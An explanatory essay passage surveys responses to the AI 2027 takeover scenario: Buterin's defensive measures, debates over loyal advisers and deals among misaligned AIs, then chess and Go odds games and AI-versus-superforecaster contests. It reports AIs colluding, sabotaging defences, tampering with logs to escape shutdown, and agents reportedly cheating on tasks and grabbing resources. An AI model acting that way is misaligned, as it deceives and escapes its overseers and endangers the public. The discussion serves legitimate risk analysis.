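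If an AI gave officials excellent but slightly slanted advice, the harm would be more like that of social media than that of a car crash, because nobody could point to the moment it happened. *AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out the military, where a government may accept risks at home to avoid falling behind an enemy. Its examples give some reason to expect companies to be careful with products that fail visibly, but little reason to expect governments to be careful with secret ones that seem to work.

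### What they changed in 2026

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better, would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better design can't remove them. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved such self-improvement.

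That qualification has since become more prominent. In a July talk at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The three researchers still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than any shortage of capability.

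In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan separated their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Slow adoption explains why AI changes the labour market gradually, but attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. They were writing about human attackers, but the same is true of a misaligned AI that breaks into computers or steals money. Withholding permission isn't enough to stop such a system, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society has prepared.

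## Vitalik Buterin's reply, in which defenders have advanced AI too

Vitalik Buterin grants most of the plot of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument. He disputes the ending, in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone within hours and meets hardly any resistance.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and it would be odd if people who had those cures still had today's ventilation and vaccines. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in people's buildings.

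### Stopping an epidemic

Buterin would combine several kinds of protection. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air. With continuous testing, people would learn within hours that they were infected and could quarantine. Sensors that read genetic sequences would detect new viruses, which PCR tests can't do because they detect only sequences that have already been identified. New treatments would strengthen people's immune systems against infections in general.

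Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, early quarantine by 3, and even crude immune boosting by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He puts the combined reduction at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by *R*₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Measles is usually quoted at 12 to 18, although some estimates fall outside that range.

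| *R*₀ for measles | After a 10-fold cut | After an 18-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

So a tenfold cut would not stop measles in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would stop it except at the very top of measles' *R*₀ range, where each case would still cause one more. Buterin's claim therefore holds only at the upper end of his own estimate. Either cut would be more than enough to stop a disease like early Covid, which had an *R*₀ of around 3.

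Reducing transmission can spare many people even if it doesn't stop an epidemic. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, a disease with an *R*₀ of 12 eventually infects practically everyone. At 1.8 it infects about 73 percent, and at 1.2 about 31 percent. This difference matters because the attack in *AI 2027* has to reach almost everybody.

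Multiplying the three factors assumes that each measure prevents the same share of infections whether or not the others are in place. But the measures may overlap, for example if quarantine mostly keeps people out of offices and schools where the air is already clean. In the worst case, clean air would have prevented every infection that quarantine prevents, and the two together would cut transmission by a factor of 4 instead of 12. With the immune boost, the total would be 6, leaving measles at 2 to 3. If each measure mostly prevented infections that the others miss, the total could be more than 18. The measures could also fail together, since a long power cut would switch off lamps, fans and sensors at once.

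Partial adoption is a bigger problem. If the full 18-fold protection covers 90 percent of the occasions on which a disease could spread, and the other 10 percent have no protection, transmission falls to 0.1 + 0.9/18, or 0.15, of its original level. That is less than a 7-fold cut, and even the lower estimate for measles would fall only to 1.8. Getting that estimate below 1 would take just over 97 percent coverage. On LessWrong, the online forum where Kokotajlo reposted the essay, a commenter called Viliam guessed that less than 1 percent of people would prepare. That seems too pessimistic for air filters, which governments could require in buildings as they require smoke alarms, but refitting the world's buildings would take years.

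Buterin agrees that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He also admits that these measures wouldn't protect against some of the other weapons in the story, such as mosquito-sized drones, but he doubts that those weapons could bring such a sudden victory.

### Secure computers and loyal advisers

Buterin expects defence to win in the long run in computer security, though many experts in the field think attackers will always find a way in. He expects this because either side can find a flaw in a program, but the developer can look first. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it on every program before release. He concedes that attackers will find a great many flaws with such a tool while only they have it.

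Buterin expects some flaws to remain where people struggle to specify what a program should do, and in unimportant software that nobody bothers to secure. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. His evidence is thin, because it rests partly on a bug-rate trend from an AI-generated survey. But he also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot produce code without such flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* claims.

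In *AI 2027*, however, those copies work for the attacker. They could presumably write secure code, but they have no reason to write it for the people they plan to kill. Real defenders have so far had more help. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in an anniversary post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall that Anthropic found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model, then announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 to head off a security crisis. This help depended on the people who controlled the AI wanting to provide it.

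To counter manipulation, Buterin wants a more fragmented internet that no single AI could dominate, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is loyal to its owner. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. A Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early, very limited example of such an adviser. Buterin doubts that everyone could have a good adviser in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

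Kokotajlo asks who would build the advisers. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent might have an AI strong enough to check OpenBrain's, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to *test* an AI for loyalty by 2028, since the AIs would then have to hide any tests they had discovered themselves.

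In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated halting AI development, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that chatbots encourage). His point was that a defence that could be built may not exist when people need it. Scam protection has a better chance of being ready in time, because people will pay for it.

### Preconditions and deterrence

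Buterin thinks collective defences would work only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, control physical security, and Consensus-1 (the AI that carries out the attack in *AI 2027*) does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack all their defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, because governments might all rely on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or might combine local and open-source technology. Finnveden doubted that AI-run police forces could hold out against a national army, and suggested putting different companies' AIs in charge of different military units. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible but didn't expect it to happen in his story, because it would slow the race with China and because officials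 had already decided that OpenBrain's AI was safe.

Even imperfect defences could deter an attack. Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack was likely to fail even partially. If it values its present position at 90, complete control at 100 and the aftermath of a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Defences with a one-in-five chance of working would therefore deter it, even though they would probably fail if it attacked anyway.

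This calculation assumes that a failed attack would leave the AI much worse off. Kokotajlo points out that defenders could survive the first attack and still lose the war. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, but it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the two largest economies in the world. If the survivors could do so little damage that a failed attack left the AI at 80 instead of 0, it would need only a 50 percent chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the AI can keep its 90 by waiting. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to attack now, even at bad odds.

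Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than his story, and perhaps more like a war. He and his colleagues were trying to keep the scenario short and simple. He still thinks people would be in a grim position if the first superintelligence were misaligned and both its makers and the government trusted it.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo thinks a world could cure cancer and still be defenceless. With the other companies absorbed or crushed, nearly all new technology would come from AIs working for OpenBrain or DeepCent. People would get cures for cancer, which wouldn't obstruct a takeover, but defences against one would arrive late, work badly or never appear. The AI researcher Abram Demski made the same objection.

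Davidson thought such sabotage would be hard to hide. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI of holding back and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied with a comparison to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways to keep that company from gaining unaccountable power, and it might well be doing none of them, yet this wouldn't convince most people that it had bad intentions.

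Finnveden thought the comparison understated the staff's influence, because if everyone at OpenBrain wanted these defences, they would have far more leverage over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't. That is a fair reading of his story, although after the Agent-4 scandal the company might have more than a few doubters.

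They also disagreed about how far behind a loyal AI could be. *AI 2027* puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several were within three months, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson's view that a six-month lag is tolerable depends on how long it takes to build things. A six-month lead means about 1.4 times as many robots if a robot force doubles every year, but eight times as many if it doubles every two months.

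Slow construction doesn't always favour the defender, though. It delays both sides if the attacker also needs factories, but an attacker that needs very little equipment can strike while the defenders still have millions of buildings to refit.

None of this helps people unless at least one AI near the frontier is loyal to them and free from the control of the disloyal ones. The dispute depends on whether that is true, and the number of strong AIs matters mainly because it affects the odds of having a loyal one. If each of five AIs had an independent 20 percent chance of being loyal, the chance that at least one was loyal would be 67 percent. But Demski expects that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If the AIs all shared the same flaw, the chance could stay near 20 percent. Even if one were loyal, people would still have to know which AI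 to believe.

### Would a disloyal AI side with people?

Even if every strong AI is misaligned, people might be able to play them off against one another. Finnveden expects the AIs to cooperate instead, but another commenter, GideonF, suggested that if there were three AIs, one might gain more by helping people defeat the other two. It could ask for 80 percent of all future resources, while a pact among the AIs would give it a third.

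Davidson pointed out that a single defector could expose the others. He also thought that people had an advantage in making deals because they have courts and laws that they intend to keep. AIs plotting a coup would be breaking laws and lying, which would make it hard for them to trust one another. Revolutionary factions often turn on each other for similar reasons. And an AI that valued each additional resource less than the last might accept a deal that gave it only a small amount.

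Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, rejected the whole idea. He argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would rig the tools. This argument is persuasive if the superintelligence is the only source of tools, but less so if a rival AI can inspect them.

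Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doubts that people would do it well. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. AIs might not need to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Beyond some level of AI capability, people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson came to agree that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to pursue useful deals and that humans might not be.

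There is now a little real evidence of AIs cooperating against their makers' wishes. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of AI agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These agents all belonged to one company, and rival AIs with different goals would have more to fight over, so the episode is better evidence that AIs can organise themselves than that rival AIs would cooperate.

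### The scenario Kokotajlo asked for

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, three to five pages long and running to about 2035. It would cover the defences people could start building now, where events diverged from the original story, and how the misaligned AIs then failed to take over. Kokotajlo predicted, though he hoped he was wrong, that Buterin would have trouble explaining who built the loyal advisers, since nobody would have the skill until 2028 and by then OpenBrain might be undermining anyone who tried.

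Buterin does not appear to have published such a scenario. He did contribute to the *d/acc Pathway* (short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote for the Foresight Institute. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the pathway as a plausible future up to 2035 and a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction. It isn't a branch of Kokotajlo's story. A reader, Shanzson, did attempt a branch in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, in which robots kill people, a struggling AI company releases a virus and a new president negotiates a pause with China. People are rescued through politics in this version, so it hardly tests Buterin's defences.

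The fullest alternative is *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (Veld, 2026), which Steven Veld wrote with help from the *AI 2027* team. In it, three American companies are within a month of one another, and one of them, Elaris Labs, produces a loyal AI called Elara-3. The government has Elara-3 and the misaligned Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as a threat, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it has already allied itself with DeepCent's AI, and it later escapes and offers its services to other governments.

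The two misaligned AIs eventually put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent. They threaten war and negotiate instead of giving up, as Buterin's argument would suggest they should, because Elara-3 is improving quickly and waiting would leave them with nothing. Under the deal the AIs reach, the misaligned pair get three-quarters of space, Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and people keep the Earth. This outcome fits both Buterin's expectation that a loyal rival would change the ending and Finnveden's that the disloyal AIs would cooperate. However, Veld made the loyal rival easier to get by assuming that alignment was slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*.

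Buterin has since considered how to avoid depending on one company. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) opposes a plan Scott Alexander favours, in which safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible and use the lead to make their AI safe. He opposes it because if the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have one strong enough to resist it. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would distribute defensive AI tools widely. He also suggests dividing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among several countries, so that no organisation could easily get the complete set.

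Kokotajlo agrees that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But he would rather have countries jointly control the most powerful AIs, because he doesn't think people can be protected against everything. He notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. Spreading strong AI more widely would also help some attackers. Yonathan Arbel, another commenter, points out that users already remove the safeguards from open models, and that the next breakthrough might run on a small cloud server.

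## Chess and Go games in which the stronger side starts behind

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how well people could defend themselves against a far more intelligent AI if they started with most of the land, factories and weapons. Nobody can test this directly, but chess offers a small version of it. Human champions have had no real chance against the best chess programs for about twenty years, so people who want a close game start the program with fewer pieces. The results show how much material makes up for a given difference in skill in chess.

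Chess players call it giving odds when the stronger side starts with less material. At knight odds that side starts without one knight, at rook odds without one rook, and at queen odds without its queen. By the usual count a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

Skill has a scale too, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, a player whose opponent has a rating *D* points higher should score on average:

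1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an equal, 0.24 against someone 200 points stronger and 0.09 against someone 400 points stronger. International masters are usually rated around 2400 and grandmasters 2500 or more. The best programs are rated above 3500, though the formula is crude for such large gaps.

### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 blog post by titotal, describes an ordinary player's attempt to find the handicap at which he would break even against the program Stockfish 14. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The rating formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. He thinks his true chance is even lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

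With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. The formula predicts that score for someone about 380 points stronger than his opponent, so the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him. He tried to avoid big blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

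When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, he won two games out of four. A rook is nominally worth only a point less than two bishops, but at rook odds he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and needed about 30 more to win one. At knight odds he lost every time. His extra rook sat in the corner until late in the game, so until then he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the rook could join in, he had lost most of his lead. A country whose advantage lay in factories that took two years to convert to weapons production would have a similar problem.

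As a child, titotal often lost to his father, a strong tournament player, even when he started with an extra queen. Extra material helps less when a player doesn't know how to use it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess programmer whom titotal quotes, says an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably give a piece away by accident anyway.

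### Programs that learn to play from behind

Stockfish is a poor guide to how well a superhuman player could do with a handicap. It looks for the move that gives the best result against perfect replies. That works very well in an even game, but with a queen missing, every move loses to perfect replies, and Stockfish does little to favor positions in which a person is likely to make a mistake.

Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which originally learned chess by playing against itself, to do that. Their first change was a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker replies. They then began retraining its neural network for particular handicaps, using between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers.

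In the training games, Leela starts a piece down against a second network that imitates human players, and the two never swap sides. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same discussion that Leela's network therefore learns to play at odds as one colour and like a human as the other, so it can look for moves that people tend to miss.

In February 2025, the developers also changed how Leela looks ahead. An ordinary search that examines a trap for long enough finds the reply that defeats it and drops the idea, even if hardly any person would have found that reply. The new search treats the opponent as a fallible human however far ahead it looks, but also does some ordinary searching to keep the bot from blundering. Mcgowan says that with enough thinking time the search still rejects its traps, which the developers want to fix.

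The bots therefore play for practical chances. A move that a perfect opponent would punish at once can be the best one available if most people would miss the right reply. Kaufman defended this approach in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), writing that a 1 percent chance of saving a game is better than a 0.001 percent chance.

### What the bots have achieved

The retraining made Leela much stronger at knight odds. In March 2024, before it began, the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 at that handicap, although it was running on four top-end graphics cards. That autumn, a retrained version lost only two of 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, as Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Lenderman also had more time than Navara, with fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move.

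Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest chess players, faced the knight-odds bot in May 2025 at blitz, meaning a few minutes per player. He planned to play three games but continued to sixteen in search of a second win, finishing with one win, two draws and thirteen losses. That was better than the earlier results Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, where players in the world's top 50 scored 4 percent, without a win, in 80 games against the same version.

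Nakamura then tried rook odds, expecting the larger handicap to help more than it did. He lost 9½–4½, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) also records a drawn match at queen odds in the even faster bullet format. That July the bot played without its queen against Jaan Ehlvest, once fifth in the world and still rated at grandmaster level at 63. It won three of their four three-minute games, according to a post by Kaufman that Restrepo (2025) quotes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Ehlvest thought he had lost mainly because he moved too fast.

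A former top-five player lost with the same extra queen that had let an amateur beat Stockfish nine times out of ten. Some of the difference is due to the time control, but much of it comes from the program. Anyone who had used titotal's games in 2023 to estimate how large a handicap superhuman chess skill could overcome would have guessed far too low.

People do much better when they have time to think. The most careful test was a match with prize money in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, described in Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Each human player had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, a slow format known as classical chess. The bot played at blitz speed, in up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

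Its opponents had an average rating of 2166. The bot scored 22 points (18 for the wins and 4 for the draws) and they scored 9. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating at which that result would be exactly average:

2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2166 + 155 = 2321

That is just above the 2300 rating needed for the FIDE Master title. The estimate rests on only 31 games, so allowing for chance alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The estimate may also be too low because twelve of the seventeen players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

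Kaufman estimates from these games that in classical chess an international master rated about 2400 would break even with the bot at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. A match with the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin fits the second estimate fairly well. He won two, drew five and lost one of eight classical games at knight odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Both wins came in the first two games. After the first day the organisers let the bot search 50% more positions per move, which still took only about a second and a half, and it did better than Benjamin in the remaining games.

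In blitz, the rook-odds bot's results against top-50 grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its rating from Jerusalem. According to Lc0, the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical chess is about 500 points, so a handicap seems to make time matter more. By the Elo formula, a person who broke even with the bot in classical games would score only about 3 percent against a blitz opponent 600 points stronger. The comparison is imperfect because the blitz opponents were much better players, and the bot tends to get higher performance ratings against strong opposition. When it is far behind, it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones turn down.

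In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore a bot that gave up its queen in return for only a knight, over at least thirty consecutive blitz games within sixteen hours. At three minutes a game nobody came close, and the bot scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second a move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14 after a bad first day. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) adds that this bot had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

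Kaufman's next challenge opened on 21 March and offered the same prize against a bot without its two knights, which he considered a slightly larger handicap. He expected that winning at three minutes a game would again take someone of about Xiong's strength. A few days earlier, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had convincingly beaten that bot in test games played with the extra second a move.

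| Human player | Handicap | Time for each player | Score, bot–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, before retraining | Knight | 3 to 5 minutes, plus 1 to 3 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3½–4½ |
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
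| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Ehlvest | Queen | 3 minutes | 3–1 |

### Why people lose winning positions

A person who starts a rook up has a winning position and only needs to keep the advantage, but in Jerusalem this was very hard. Lc0 used Stockfish to grade how close each player's moves came to the best ones. Nobody who scored below 97 percent accuracy won, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The bot kept the positions so complicated that most people eventually overlooked something and lost what remained of a gradually shrinking lead.

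Kaufman (2026) says in *Queen for Knight challenge* that people lose partly through tactical mistakes and partly because the bot gradually outplays them. The two causes are hard to separate, since a player who has used most of his time defending a difficult position is likely to blunder eventually. At full queen odds, the bot usually wins only if the person makes a fairly obvious mistake.

The best defence is to make the game simpler. Before his match, Navara played through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) lists the few rules he settled on: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, aim for quiet positions, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. Even so, he drew one endgame he was winning with an extra knight. He boxed in the enemy king so thoroughly that Leela could give away its last movable pawns and leave itself without a legal move.

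David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, came to a similar conclusion when he beat another program, Komodo, at knight odds in 2020. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, he writes that he did better by simplifying at all costs than by looking for the objectively strongest move. He also listed positions to avoid, including ones that became open and tactical straight from the opening.

For the same reason, the side with less material should usually avoid even exchanges. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Leela sometimes breaks this rule to get rid of a well-placed enemy piece. Sadler describes games in which it made such exchanges and then used its pawns to restrict the opponent's remaining pieces until the opponent could not use the extra material.

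### Go, where weak players have beaten superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before the game begins. The strongest programs can give top professionals a handicap of about two stones, perhaps three. In January 2018, Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite starting with two stones.

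But Go also provides the best evidence that a much worse player can exploit a flaw in a superhuman player's game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacking program's groups and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones.

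People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo would ordinarily have been the favourite against him by a huge margin in a game with no handicap.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. A program can evidently play far better than people on average and still have a weakness that its developers know about and have tried to remove.

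Before both Pelrine's wins and Leela's, a computer practised against a fixed opponent, or an imitation of one, until it found mistakes that the opponent would keep making. Leela was the stronger player, but the Go researchers used this method to help the weaker one. If people could study a copy of a dangerous AI before it acted, they might find a blind spot to exploit. They would be much less likely to find one during a crisis.

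### From games to conflict

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and argued that there is little point in going into the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur can win with an extra queen. People who caught a hostile AI early might have a much bigger advantage, since it would still rely on them for electricity and computers, and they could fire a missile at its data centre.

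Leela's results undermine the numbers in this reply but not the principle, since a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however clever the player is. But neither side can say what advantage in a war corresponds to a queen. titotal himself says it would have to be an advantage in numbers of far more than 30 percent, because generals have won battles against much worse odds, and small expeditions have sometimes conquered large states.

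Several differences between chess and real conflict favour the more intelligent side. Both chess players can see the whole board and know they are playing. In *AI 2027*, officials regard Agent-5 as their best adviser for years while it prepares to remove them. A commenter on titotal's post objected that a malevolent AI would not reveal itself at its weakest, so people might never get to use their early advantage.

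Chess pieces also can't change sides, whereas an AI might bribe or deceive people into working for it, or make a deal with another AI. The AI could also invent a weapon that nobody had planned for. The odds games give some reason to think that more options help the stronger player, since Leela does best on a crowded board and loses most of its chances once many pieces have been captured.

Time also matters. Chess players take turns, so even a program that thinks thousands of times faster than its opponent gets only one move for each of its opponent's. A real AI could act many times before a committee next met. A sudden crisis would therefore be more like blitz, or worse, while a struggle that depended on building factories would be more like classical chess, where people have time to notice a trap. The 600-point gap suggests that slowing events down could help people as much as a good deal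 of extra material would.

People could also simplify their contest with an AI by restricting which networks it can reach, keeping critical machinery under manual control or shutting some systems down. Each of these would leave the AI fewer ways to surprise them. In chess, an even exchange does the leading player almost no harm, but a government that switched off its AI would lose whatever useful work the AI was doing and might fall behind a rival that kept its own running.

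Other differences favour the defenders. Leela's skill at odds depends on an enormous amount of practice, including more than a million games that the bots had played on Lichess by December 2025, on top of the training games. Losing any of these games had no further consequences for the bots. An AI can practise parts of a takeover, for example by breaking into simulated networks, but it can't practise dealing with real governments that have discovered the attempt. The nearest chess equivalent may be the version of Leela that Navara beat, which had not yet trained for the handicap. This comparison could be too hopeful, because a more general intelligence might need far less practice. Navara, for instance, prepared from a few hundred games.

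Bans on computer assistance also protect the bot, and a real AI would have no such protection. The organisers in Jerusalem imposed a ban, and Kaufman would not pay his prize to anyone he suspected of using a computer. A player with an extra rook who was allowed to consult Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela, even if Stockfish were somewhat the weaker program. titotal likewise concludes that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one. This is close to Buterin's idea of loyal advisers, and Kokotajlo's objection to that idea still applies, because people in *AI 2027* have no AI they can trust, whereas a chess player can download an honest program for free.

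A chess program that loses can play again, but an AI that fails to seize power may not get another chance. The bot won 58 percent of its rook-odds games in Jerusalem, which is remarkable in chess. Those would be poor odds for a coup if failure meant being shut down, which is why Agent-5 waits. A takeover becomes more likely if many AIs can each make an attempt, because only one of them has to succeed.

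The value of an advantage in resources also depends on how well people use it. Navara knew from long experience what to do with an extra knight, and he still studied his opponent for days. No government has fought a superhuman AI. In its first such conflict, a government might be more like the child who lost to his father despite having an extra queen, especially if nobody had worked out beforehand which systems to disconnect and who had the authority to do it.

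## Forecasting contests between AI systems and expert forecasters

An AI trying to gain power over people would have to anticipate elections and recessions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events, because so much of the error left in those people's forecasts is due to chance. Several contests now compare AI systems with human forecasters directly.

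### What a ceiling does to the scores

Most of these contests use the Brier score, where lower is better. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 80 percent averages 0.22. The difference is small, but someone else could make a lot of money from the mistake. If a betting market put the chance at 80 percent, someone who knew better could pay 20 cents for a contract worth 30 cents on average, since it pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen.

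The mistake is also hard to detect, because luck affects the scores on any one question far more than skill. A contest would need about 660 independent questions like this one to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the first forecaster was better. Two forecasters with similar scores may both be near the ceiling, or they may differ in ways a short contest can't reveal.

### ForecastBench and the finding of parity

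The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main contest that compares AI with superforecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and betting markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. For these, entrants normally also see the platform's probability, usually called the market price, as it stood ten days before forecasts are due.

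The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The AI systems now on the leaderboard answered later sets, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's.

At the end of 2025, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 improved on that a year later with 0.102. If that trend continued, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

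The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

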